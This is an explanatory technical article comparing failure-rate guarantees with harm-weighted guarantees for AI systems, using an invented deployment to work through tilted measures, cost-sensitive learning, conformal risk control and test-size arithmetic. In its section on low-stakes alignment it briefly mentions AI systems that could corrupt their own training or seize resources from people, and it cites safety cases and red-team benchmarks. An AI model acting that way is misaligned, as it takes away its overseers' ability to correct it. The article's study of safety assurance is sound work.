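# Severity-weighted and frequency-weighted guarantees about AI failures

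## What a failure guarantee counts

AI systems such as language models respond to requests with answers, program code, or actions such as issuing a refund. Some of these outputs are wrong, and a few of the wrong ones do serious harm. A failure guarantee is an upper limit on failures or the harm they do, backed by tests or mathematical proof, which a developer offers to the people who will rely on the system. The limit can apply to how often the system fails, with every request counting equally, or to how much harm its failures do, with a request to adjust a hospital's drug pump counting far more than a request for a birthday poem. The choice matters because it can reverse the ranking of two systems.

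Here, a *failure* is an output or action that breaks the stated requirement, and there are no partial failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses the word a little more broadly, for any departure from correct service, so a system can fail even when it obeys its specification, if the specification was inadequate. The narrower definition makes failures easier to count but leaves out harmful outputs that no requirement forbids.

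The *stakes* of a request x, written s(x), are the harm that a failure on it would cause. The *severity* of a particular failure is the harm it does cause, which may depend on the output as well as the request. A question about a drug dose has high stakes whatever the system replies. A reply that gets the dose wrong by a twentieth and one that gets it wrong by a factor of ten are both failures, but the second is much more severe.

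The *reference measure* is the weighting over requests used to compute a failure rate. A claim that a system fails 1% of the time is incomplete without it. The obvious choice is to weight each kind of request by how often users send it, but nobody knows those frequencies exactly. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) points out that engineers can never perfectly characterise the inputs an autonomous vehicle will meet. Instead, they divide the number of failures by the number of test inputs, which treats all inputs as equally probable. The measured rate therefore approximates the real one only to the extent that the test inputs reflect expected use.

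In symbols, let X be a request drawn at random from actual use, and let F be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it does not. A *frequency-weighted bound* is then

P(F = 1) ≤ ε,

and a *severity-weighted bound* is

E[s(X)·F] ≤ h,

where E stands for the average over requests and over any randomness in the system's outputs. The limit ε is a plain probability. The limit h is an amount of harm per request, in whatever unit s uses, so nobody can state it without first putting numbers on harm.

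Recent work on AI risk often computes expected harm this way, pathway by pathway. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a benchmark failure rate by the real-world prevalence of the behaviour and the severity of each realised harm, on the ground that exposure frequency alone does not capture risk. For deliberate misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attack attempts per year by their probability of success and the harm of each success. Because it includes the yearly number of attempts, its result is harm per year instead of harm per request.

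### An invented deployment

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day, which fall into three classes. The numbers in this example are invented, and the catastrophic class is not based on any legal definition of catastrophe.

| Class | Share of requests | Requests a day | Stakes | Model A fails on | Model B fails on | A's failures a day | B's failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
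| Ordinary | about 0.99 | 990 million | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 990,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Serious | 10⁻² | 10 million | 10³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 10⁹ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.01 |
| All requests | 1 | 1 billion | | 0.10% | 0.99% | about 1.0 million | about 9.9 million |

A fails about a tenth as often as B. A developer who promises at most one failure in 500 requests (ε = 0.002) can therefore release A but not B. Yet A fails on ten catastrophic requests every day, while B fails on about one every hundred days, so weighting failures by their stakes ranks B above A. Those ten daily failures are only one in 100,000 of A's failures, and removing them would lower its overall failure rate by one per hundred million requests. A model could even fail on all 100 catastrophic requests every day and still keep the promise, since ε = 0.002 permits two million failures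 a day.

The reference measure alone can also reverse the ranking. If a tester built an evaluation set with a third of its items from each class and counted all failures equally, A would fail on about 3.4% of items and B on about 0.4%. The models are unchanged and the tester has assigned no harm numbers, so the reversal comes entirely from how often the rare class appears in the test.

### One request and many requests

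Both bounds concern a single request drawn from use. People who worry about catastrophes usually want to know something else, namely whether a catastrophic failure will happen at all. If the system fails with probability p on each of N requests, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this is close to Np while Np is also small, and it approaches 1 as Np grows. Model B fails on one catastrophic request in ten thousand. Its chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the 100 such requests it receives in a day, and about 97% over the 36,500 it receives in a year. To bring the yearly chance down to 1%, B would need a failure rate of about 2.8 in ten million on these requests, some 360 times lower than its current rate. Model A is almost certain to fail on at least one catastrophic request within the first day.

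In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider the case where the probability of a failure differs from query to query. They sample many outputs from the same query and record what fraction show the unwanted behaviour, for instance usable instructions for making chlorine gas. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing the behaviour, the chance that n queries produce it at least once is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where ∏ is the product over all n queries. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest probabilities. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so a behaviour can be absent from every test and still appear in use.

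Independence is an assumption here, and failures may well cluster because copies of one model share its weaknesses and users share prompts that cause failures. For a given expected number of failures, clustering lowers the chance of having any but raises the average number when they do occur. Np is still an upper bound on the chance of at least one failure, because that chance can never exceed the expected number of failures.

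A per-request bound on catastrophic failures therefore means little to an outsider without the number of requests. For ordinary requests, the probability of at least one failure is useless, because it is practically 1 for both models within a minute and people don't much mind these failures.

### When average performance is enough

In some deployments, a guarantee about average behaviour is enough. Paul Christiano (2021) described this condition in *Low Stakes Alignment* as a tool for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about average behaviour over periods far longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. Developers must therefore be able to correct the system before the damage from many small decisions becomes irreversible.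 Among other things, this rules out AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest difference in value that any single decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the system's total shortfall relative to an aligned model to at most a constant times ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks as the deployment goes on. The system behaves badly for a while whenever the requests change, and then adapts. The standard proof covers only convex losses, the bowl-shaped error functions on which gradient methods work well. For neural networks, Christiano offers a heuristic argument. He assumes a perfect training objective in both cases.

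This guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage that can happen before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. Whether it is small depends partly on how the developer deploys the system. In the invented deployment, the catastrophic class alone sets ρ at 10⁹. If the developer refuses that class's 100 requests a day, or hands them to people, ρ drops to 10³ and guaranteeing the average begins to look sensible.

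Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Training is supposed to keep the share of wrong outputs below some ε, and Buhl and colleagues argue separately that an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in that setting. They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for alignment along these lines.

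Christiano points out, however, that even when every decision is small, things can go very wrong if people cannot understand what the system is doing, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that each look harmless. Retraining corrects only the errors that a person or a reliable procedure recognises. A low failure rate is therefore good evidence in a low-stakes setting only if the people counting failures can recognise them.

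### Frequency and consequence in engineering

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did, and they track the frequency and severity of failures separately. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that avoids failures more frequent *and* more severe than is acceptable. Engineers grade failures by severity and generally set a maximum acceptable probability for each level. The levels range from minor failures, whose harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic ones, whose harm is orders of magnitude larger than that benefit or too large to compare with it.

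*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, describes how risk assessors combine likelihood and severity in practice. They estimate likelihood to the nearest factor of ten, sort consequences into categories (first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability, death), and plot each hazard on a grid called a risk matrix. They fix a time interval, typically a year, so that likelihoods are comparable. For financial risks, they may multiply probability by cost to get an expected loss. For safety risks, they typically try to reduce the worst ones to an acceptable level instead. The yearly interval matters for model B, whose one-in-ten-thousand failure rate seems low but amounts to a 97% chance of at least one failure a year.

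Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define risk as a list of scenarios, each with its likelihood and its consequence. They object to multiplying probability by consequence because doing so equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss. They prefer a curve showing, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Similar curves for the invented deployment can use daily failure counts. Model A has about a million failures a day with stakes of at least 1, about 10,010 with stakes of at least 1,000, and 10 with stakes of a billion. Model B has about 9.9 million, 10,000, and 0.01 at the same levels. The curves cross between the ordinary and the serious class, which no single average could show.

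Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, apply the two columns to AI agents, systems that act through software tools. One of their scores is the share of tasks in which the agent violates no constraint. Another is the average severity of violations, counting only the tasks that have them. They multiply violation probability by expected severity to get a safety score, and credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, which is odd given what Kaplan and Garrick wrote about it. They leave the safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the rest would look fine in such an average. The severity column also has to be read with the frequency column, because if model B made ten times as many trivial mistakes, its average severity per failure would fall without making anyone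 safer.

### From failure to harm

For simplicity, the three-class example assumes that every failure in a class does the full harm of that class. One failure on a catastrophic request counts as a harm of 10⁹, regardless of what the model wrote or who was there to catch it.

An identity in *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, shows what this leaves out. Expected loss from failures equals the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, times the average severity of the harm when it occurs. The identity is ordinary probability theory, though the method as a whole has not been empirically validated. The simplification sets the middle factor to 1 and the last factor to s(x).

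If human reviewers stop nine in ten of the catastrophic failures of both models, the simplified figures overstate the harm of A and B in that class by the same factor of ten, and the comparison between them in that class is still valid. If B's rare failures are more plausible than A's and slip past the reviewers, the figures overstate B's harm by less, which makes B look better relative to A than it is. Whether the simplification is cautious also depends on what s(x) measures. If s(x) is the worst harm that a failure on the request could do, the computed harm can only be too high. Buhl and colleagues deliberately make a similar choice when they assume that every remaining error has the worst possible result. If s(x) is a typical harm for the class, a model whose failures are worse than typical will do more damage than the bound suggests. Harm can also arise without a failure, through misuse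 or through behaviour that the designers intended. Srivastava keeps those pathways separate from the identity, and neither P(F = 1) nor E[s(X)·F] includes them.

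## How severity weighting changes the reference measure

If every failure on a request x does the same harm, s(x), then expected harm equals a constant times an ordinary failure probability computed over a different mix of requests.

### The tilting identity

Let P(x) be the share of actual use that request x makes up, and f(x) the probability that the system fails on it. Expected harm per request is

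E[s(X)·F] = Σ P(x)·s(x)·f(x),

where the sum runs over all requests. The products P(x)·s(x) are not probabilities, because they add up to the *mean stakes*

S = Σ P(x)·s(x)

and not to one. Dividing each product by S gives the *tilted measure*,

Q(x) = P(x)·s(x)/S,

which does add up to one. Replacing P(x)·s(x) by S·Q(x) in the first formula then gives

E[s(X)·F] = S · Σ Q(x)·f(x) = S · P_Q(F = 1),

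where P_Q(F = 1) is the probability of failure when requests come from Q instead of from actual use. Stakes must not be negative, and S must be finite and above zero. A promise that expected harm is at most h is therefore the same as a promise that the failure probability under Q is at most h/S.

In the invented deployment, the calculation looks like this:

| Class | Share of use (P) | Share × stakes | Share of Q | A's harm per request | B's harm per request |
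|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9% | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Serious | 10⁻² | 10 | 9.0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁷ | 100 | 90.1% | 10 | 0.010 |
| All requests | 1 | S ≈ 111 | 100% | about 10.0 | about 0.030 |

Under Q, the catastrophic class rises from one request in ten million to nine in ten. Model A fails a tenth as often as model B by frequency but does about 335 times the harm. Under Q, A fails 9.0% of the time and B fails 0.027% of the time, and multiplying either rate by 111 gives that model's expected harm. If the developer promises h = 0.05, the limit on the failure rate under Q is about 0.045%. B meets this limit, and A exceeds it by a factor of 200. Nearly all of A's harm comes from its ten catastrophic failures a day. B's harm is split almost evenly between the classes, so its developer would now gain about as much from eliminating ordinary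 mistakes as from eliminating catastrophic ones.

In Srivastava's identity, expected harm is the overall failure rate times the average severity of a failure, which is 0.10% times about 10,000 for A and 0.99% times about 3 for B. Both factors change with the model. In the tilted version, expected harm is S times the failure rate under Q. S depends only on what people ask and what is at stake, so only the failure rate under Q changes with the model. Someone choosing between A and B for one deployment can therefore ignore S, because it is the same for both.

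Someone promising a particular h cannot ignore S. Suppose the service receives 200 catastrophic requests a day instead of the assumed 100. S rises from 111 to 211, and A's expected harm doubles to about 20. A's failure rate under Q rises only from 9.0% to 9.5%, because the catastrophic class already made up most of Q. A developer who tested on the correct mix but multiplied by the old S would report a harm of about 10.5, roughly half the true figure. S can also change after release, for instance if a better model attracts riskier requests.

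Multiplying all stakes by ten leaves Q unchanged and multiplies S and h by ten, but this rescaling makes sense only on a ratio scale, where twice the number means twice the harm. Srivastava applies the expected-loss identity only to kinds of harm that have such a scale, such as money or hours of outage. For other kinds of harm, Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches a given level, which avoids averaging grades as if they were quantities.

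The identity also works in reverse, so any test set whose mix differs from actual use is a tilted measure for some set of stakes, even if the tester had none in mind. The test set with a third of its items from each class corresponds to stakes of 1 for an ordinary request, 99 for a serious one and 9.9 million for a catastrophic one. Anyone who reads its failure rate as a measure of harm is accepting those ratios.

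### The same theorem in machine learning

Researchers in cost-sensitive learning, which trains classifiers when some mistakes are worse than others, have used this identity for decades. The usual reference is Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003), *Cost Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. Langford's web page of such results, *Machine Learning Reductions*, lists it as a way to turn classification with weighted examples into plain classification.

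Beygelzimer and Langford (2008), in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, restate the theorem, which they call a "folk theorem". Each example consists of an input x, a correct label y and a weight w, the cost of getting that example wrong. Let w̄ be the average weight under the original distribution P, and let Q be P multiplied by w/w̄. Then for every classifier c,

P_Q(c(x) ≠ y) = (1/w̄) · E_P[w · 1(c(x) ≠ y)],

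where 1(·) equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With w as the stakes and w̄ as S, this is the tilting identity. The practical benefit is that an algorithm that knows nothing about costs can minimise them. The method, called costing, goes through the training examples and keeps each with probability proportional to its weight, so that the survivors are in effect a sample from Q. It trains an ordinary classifier on several such samples and averages the results. A tester could sample evaluation requests in the same way.

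The constant w̄ doesn't matter for training, because the classifier with the lowest error under Q also has the lowest expected harm under P, whatever the value of w̄. This may be why it gets little attention in the literature on training, but a guarantee stated in units of harm has to include it.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) applies the same reasoning to scoring. It weights positive examples by the cost of missing one and negative examples by the cost of a false alarm, rescales the weights, and computes accuracy. When each type of error has one fixed cost, maximising this weighted accuracy is equivalent to minimising total cost. Having only two possible answers helps because the classifier can be wrong in only one way on any example.

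*Not All Errors Are Equal* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of this kind to decide which tasks should get extra computing time from a language model. The method minimises the sum over tasks of w·(1 − p), where w is the task's weight and p is the probability of a correct answer. With equal weights, this is average error. The main test uses SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks taken from public bug reports. With a fixed computing budget, sending the tasks with the most serious consequences to the stronger systems raised success on those tasks to 51.1%, compared with 19.4% when tasks were chosen at random. Overall accuracy did not change, so a frequency-weighted measure would have shown no improvement.

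The weights depend only on the task, so they can be estimated before any model attempts it. A grader with access to the correct fix placed 44 tasks in the top severity class. Working from the bug report alone, a small language model placed 39 of those tasks in the top class and none in the bottom class. But fewer than half of all the tasks it placed in the top class belonged there, so a tilted measure built from its estimates would give harmless tasks too much weight.

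### Converting one bound into the other

A failure rate of at most ε limits expected harm, because no failure can do more than the maximum stakes:

E[s(X)·F] ≤ ε · s_max.

For ε = 0.002 and maximum stakes of 10⁹, the limit on expected harm is two million units per request, which is useless because a model that failed on every request would do only 111. Assuming that the permitted failures fall on the highest-stakes requests first gives a tighter limit. A failure rate of 0.002 is enough to cover the whole catastrophic class, which contributes 100 units, and about a fifth of the serious class, which adds 2. The guarantee alone therefore implies only that expected harm is at most about 102. A meets the guarantee and does a tenth of that harm, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect so little.

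Guaranteeing a harm of at most 0.05 through the failure rate alone would require an ε of 5 × 10⁻¹¹. At a billion requests a day, that allows one failure every twenty days, counting even minor failures such as a flawed birthday poem.

The conversion works better when the maximum stakes are close to the mean. If the developer refuses all catastrophic requests, s_max falls to 1,000 and S to about 11, and the promise of ε = 0.002 limits expected harm to 2. Buhl and colleagues need this kind of conversion for their datacentre. Refusing catastrophic requests also reverses the comparison of the models, because A then does about 0.011 units of harm per request and B does about 0.020.

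In the other direction, dividing by the minimum stakes gives

P(F = 1) ≤ h / s_min.

With h = 0.05 and minimum stakes of 1, at most 5% of requests can end in failure, which is a decent bound on B's actual 0.99%. The bound no longer holds when some failures have stakes of zero, because a model could then fail on all such requests without adding to the measured harm. The lowest of He and colleagues' three weights is zero, for faults in formatting and documentation. They describe it as a reference level, not a claim that such faults are harmless. That is reasonable for dividing up computing time, but a guarantee with the same weights would allow the system to get every formatting task wrong.

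A severity-weighted bound is much more informative about rare, catastrophic requests than a frequency-weighted one. The probability that a request has stakes of at least t and ends in failure cannot exceed h/t. With h = 0.05, the service would have at most one catastrophic failure every twenty days on average, or one in 2,000 catastrophic requests.

### Letting the weights grow

Someone who wants to give high-stakes requests more weight than Q does can raise the stakes to a power k before tilting. At k = 0 the tilted measure matches actual use, and at k = 1 it is Q. At k = 2 the catastrophic class has all but about one ten-millionth of the weight. As k grows further, the failure probability under the tilted measure approaches the failure rate on catastrophic requests alone, which is 10% for A and 0.01% for B. If one request had higher stakes than all others, nearly all the weight would fall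 on it for large k, and the guarantee would in effect cover only that request.

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes a related limit for training. Its objective, for a loss f(xᵢ) on each of N examples, is

(1/t) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(t·f(xᵢ))].

As t approaches zero this becomes the average loss, and as t grows it becomes the largest loss. The tilt here applies to losses the model incurs, whereas Q tilts towards high stakes even where the model performs perfectly, so the two limits can differ. Over a long enough deployment, A and B will each fail on some catastrophic request, so the largest loss is 10⁹ for both, even though their failure rates on the catastrophic class differ a thousandfold.

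### When severity depends on the output

So far, each request has had a single level of harm. Suppose a tenth of requests are questions about drug doses and the rest are about spelling. A spelling mistake does a harm of 1, a slightly wrong dose does 10, and a dose wrong by a factor of ten does 1,000. Both models get 1% of the spelling questions wrong. Model C gets 10% of the dose questions wrong, and one in a hundred of those errors is tenfold. Model D gets 1% of the dose questions wrong, and half of those errors are tenfold.

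| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on dose questions | 10% | 1% |
| Average harm of a wrong dose | 19.9 | 505 |
| Expected harm if every wrong dose counts as 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Actual expected harm | 0.21 | 0.51 |

D does about two and a half times as much harm as C, but it looks ten times safer when stakes are set at the worst possible harm.

Using the average harm of a wrong dose as the stakes makes the identity exact again. But that average is 19.9 for C and 505 for D, so each model has its own tilted measure. Dose questions make up 69% of C's measure and 98% of D's. The mean stakes are now 2.9 for C and 51.4 for D, so they no longer cancel in a comparison of the models. Under their own measures, C fails 7.2% of the time and D fails 1.0%, which again favours D, the more harmful model. Calculating either measure also requires running the model and grading its mistakes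 first.

Attaching the weight to the request and output together does not solve this. Let c(x, y) be the severity of output y on request x, with correct outputs at zero. Tilting by c(x, y) leaves only failures in the tilted measure, so the probability of failure under it is 1. The identity still holds, but it is circular because the constant in front is now the expected harm, which the tester wanted to find out.

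Cost-sensitive learning has the same difficulty when a classifier has more than two possible answers. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes earlier proposals that weight each true class by the sum of the costs of all the predictions for that class. The paper's own method lets costs depend on the prediction too, and weighting by true class alone cannot reproduce its results.

There is some evidence that language models' failures vary in this way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, compares models trained to refuse unsafe requests with models trained to give the most helpful safe answer. When models of the second kind produced unsafe content, that content tended to be less severe and less actionable. The paper's four-level scale combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm, so multiplying its grades by a separate probability of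 harm would count that probability twice.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had annotators separately rate 1,250 prompts and their responses on a scale from safe to high severity. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3.2% (40 cases). In 32 of those 40, the prompt was rated safe. A tester who gave safe prompts no weight would miss these 32 of the 141 harmful responses, though 29 of them were of low severity and none was high. The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every severity level, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. A prompt's rating is also not the same as its stakes, since a polite question about a dose is harmless as text even if a wrong answer could cause harm.

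A fixed reference measure is still possible if the tester treats different kinds of error as different failures. Tenfold dose errors have stakes of 1,000 on every dose question and zero elsewhere. All other errors have stakes of 10 on dose questions and 1 on spelling. Each kind has its own Q and S, which the tester can calculate before running either model, and the two expected harms add up to the correct 0.21 for C and 0.51 for D. Beygelzimer, Dani and colleagues use a comparable method for training in *Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, where they reduce classification with many labels, in which some errors are worse than others, to a yes-or-no problem. A guarantee requires a separate failure rate for each kind of error, measured on its own mix of requests, and a grader who can tell a slightly wrong dose from a dangerous one.

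## How much testing each bound needs

A developer who promises a failure rate has to support it with a limited number of tests. The simplest case is a test in which nothing fails. If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean result a 5% chance is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

and this is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Srivastava calculates that 29 clean tests put the rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. The tests must be independent, and they must come from the distribution that the promise covers.

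In the invented deployment, the developer needs about 1,500 tests with no failures to promise at most one failure in 500 requests. Model A fails on one request in 1,000, but it would pass this test only about 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some failures. With 9,100 requests and at most 11 failures, the developer reaches the same bound with the same confidence, and A passes about 80% of the time.

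Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to published safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A clean result on AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible rates. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

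### Bounding harm from ordinary traffic

Suppose the developer promises expected harm of at most 0.03 per request, just above model B's 0.0299, and runs n tests drawn from ordinary traffic without a failure. The failure rate is then at most 3/n, and multiplying it by the maximum stakes of 10⁹ bounds the expected harm at 3 × 10⁹/n. Lowering this bound to 0.03 takes 10¹¹ tests without a failure, or a hundred days of the service's entire traffic.

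No plausible model would pass. B would have about a billion failures on those requests, nearly all of them trivial. Knowing the class shares doesn't help, because the required failure rate, 3 in 10¹¹, is far below the catastrophic class's share of one in ten million, so all the permitted failures could fall in that class.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a system's settings so that its expected loss stays under a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases. For an AI service, λ could be how readily the system hands a request to a person. The loss on a request must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never increase with λ. The developer records the losses on n calibration requests and chooses the smallest λ for which

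(n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α,

where R(λ) is the average calibration loss and α is the limit. The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. This holds for any distribution of requests, provided that the calibration requests and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The term B/(n+1) is there because nobody has seen the loss on the next request, so the proof assumes the worst.

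In the invented deployment, the loss is the stakes of the request if the system answers and fails, and zero otherwise, so B is 10⁹. With α = 0.03, the correction B/(n+1) by itself exceeds the limit unless n is at least about 3.3 × 10¹⁰, even if the system never fails during calibration. This is a third of the previous figure because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all possible calibration sets, whereas the 3/n bound holds for at least 95% of individual test sets.

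A better rule cannot reduce the required testing by much. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve valid rules of this kind while still assuming only exchangeable data and bounded losses. But suppose one kind of request makes up a share 1/n of traffic and always does the maximum harm, B. A calibration set of n requests misses it about 37% of the time. If a rule releases the system at its least cautious setting whenever the calibration set is clean, its expected loss is at least 0.37·B/n. Keeping this below 0.03 takes about 12 billion requests.

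The method needs few examples when losses are small. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) use it to decide when one language model should pass a choice to a more conservative model or a human expert. With a maximum loss of 1, they need only a few hundred logged examples.

The condition that caution never adds harm can also fail. For example, handing an urgent drug question to a person may delay the answer until it is useless. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the developer chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces this condition with a stability condition, which roughly requires that no single calibration request affects the chosen setting much.

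### Testing on the tilted measure

In importance sampling, the tester draws requests from one distribution and reweights the results to estimate an average under another. If requests come from G instead of actual use P, the tester multiplies each result by P(x)/G(x), which gives

E_P[s(X)·F] = E_G[(P(X)/G(X))·s(X)·F].

This is valid as long as G includes every request that could contribute harm. When G is the tilted measure Q, the factor P(x)·s(x)/Q(x) equals the mean stakes S on every request. Each failure then counts as 111 units of harm, whereas in ordinary traffic one failure may count as 1 and the next as a billion. The bound on expected harm after n clean tests is 3 × 111/n, so meeting a limit of 0.03 takes about 11,000 clean tests instead of 10¹¹. Conformal risk control benefits in the same way, because with calibration requests from Q, the loss is 1 for a failure and the limit is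 0.03/111, which takes about 3,700 requests to meet.

The test on ordinary traffic and the test on Q both contain about 10,000 catastrophic requests, but these are spread among 10¹¹ others in ordinary traffic and make up 90% of the tests under Q. Importance sampling therefore saves model runs but doesn't make real catastrophic requests easier to find. If 100 arrive a day, collecting 10,000 takes a hundred days, as long as waiting for 10¹¹ requests of ordinary traffic. A developer who cannot wait has to write or generate the rest, but invented requests may be easier for the model to handle than real ones, and 10,000 variations on a hundred templates would not be 10,000 independent tests.

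B itself would usually fail this evaluation. Its expected harm is so close to the limit of 0.03 that it would get through 11,000 tests without a failure only one time in twenty. If the promised limit were 0.05, B would pass about four times in five, using about 67,000 requests from Q and allowing at most 21 failures. An evaluation that large is affordable if a program can grade the answers, but it may not be if doctors or engineers have to grade them.

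### When the catastrophic share is wrong

The figure of 11,000 depends on the tester knowing how common each class is and what its stakes are. The table shows what happens if the tester designs the test believing that one request in ten million is catastrophic, but the true share is ten times smaller or larger.

| True catastrophic share | True mean stakes | Harm still possible after 11,000 clean tests | B's true expected harm | Clean tests needed with the right mix |
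|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 21 | 0.03 | 0.021 | 2,100 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 111 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 11,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,011 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 101,000 |

If the tester overestimates the share, the promise still holds, but some of the testing is unnecessary. If the tester underestimates it by a factor of ten, the true harm can be ten times the promised limit, and the tester can't detect the error from the test results because they are all clean. A tenfold underestimate of the stakes has the same effect, since the calculation uses only the product of share and stakes. A cautious tester should therefore use the highest plausible value for each.

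The share can be measured by counting requests in the logs, without running the model. A day's billion requests should contain about 100 catastrophic ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 10%, provided they can be recognised. But a classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary request in a million would add about 1,000 harmless requests a day to the 100 real ones and overestimate the share elevenfold. A classifier that misses nine in ten catastrophic requests would produce the dangerous error in the last row of the table.

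Some kinds of failure may also not have occurred to the tester. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the total probability of failure modes that have not yet appeared in testing. The bound is valid at any time, so testers can check it as results come in and stop when they like. One experiment runs 1,000 simulated evaluations, each drawing 3,000 sessions at random from SWE-Chat, a set of 4,961 recorded sessions. Because SWE-Chat is the whole population in this experiment, the bound can be compared with the exact probability of the unseen modes. But 3,000 sessions cannot rule out a mode that occurs once in ten million requests, and in the invented deployment a mode that rare accounts for nine-tenths of the mean stakes.

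### Failure cost in software testing

In *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, Gutjahr (1995) extends measures of software reliability by E. C. Nelson (1973) and by Weiss and Weyuker (1988). He measures unreliability as the expected cost of failures under the operational distribution, the actual pattern of use. He estimates this cost by importance sampling and determines the test distribution that gives an unbiased estimate with the smallest variance.

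With failures judged yes or no, the best distribution takes only a few lines to derive. Let θ(x) be the probability that the system fails on request x, and let H be its expected harm. If tests come from G, the variance of a single reweighted result is

Σ P(x)²·s(x)²·θ(x)/G(x) − H².

Only the sum depends on G. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at least [Σ P(x)·s(x)·√θ(x)]², and it reaches this minimum when

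G(x) ∝ P(x)·s(x)·√θ(x).

The best test distribution is therefore the tilted measure with extra weight on requests where the system is likely to fail. If θ is the same everywhere, this distribution is exactly Q. If the system always fails on some requests and never on others, the distribution contains only failing requests, in proportion to the harm they contribute, and the variance is zero. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the corresponding zero-variance distribution for estimating a failure probability. In practice, though, a tester needs many examples of failures to learn this distribution.

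For model B, the best mix is about 71% catastrophic, 22% serious and 7% ordinary requests. Estimating B's harm with a standard error of 10% would take about 224,000 tests from this mix, 371,000 from Q, and 1.1 × 10¹² from ordinary traffic. For model A, the best mix is 99% catastrophic. Q is a little less efficient than the best mix for each model, but the tester can use it for both without guessing in advance how often either one fails.

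*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) splits the tests between classes differently. After t clean tests in a class, it estimates the failure probability there as 1/(t + 2) and multiplies this by the class's share of use and its stakes. It then looks for the smallest number of tests that keeps the total under a limit. In the invented deployment, the smallest plan for a limit of 0.03 needs about 6,700 clean tests, 4,700 of them on catastrophic requests. Each class gets a number of tests roughly proportional to the square root of the product of its share and its stakes. The plan needs fewer tests than testing on Q because 1/(t + 2) is a best estimate rather than a bound that holds with 95% confidence. The method also monitors how people use the system and updates the risk estimate when the pattern changes, which could help if the assumed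 catastrophic share is wrong.

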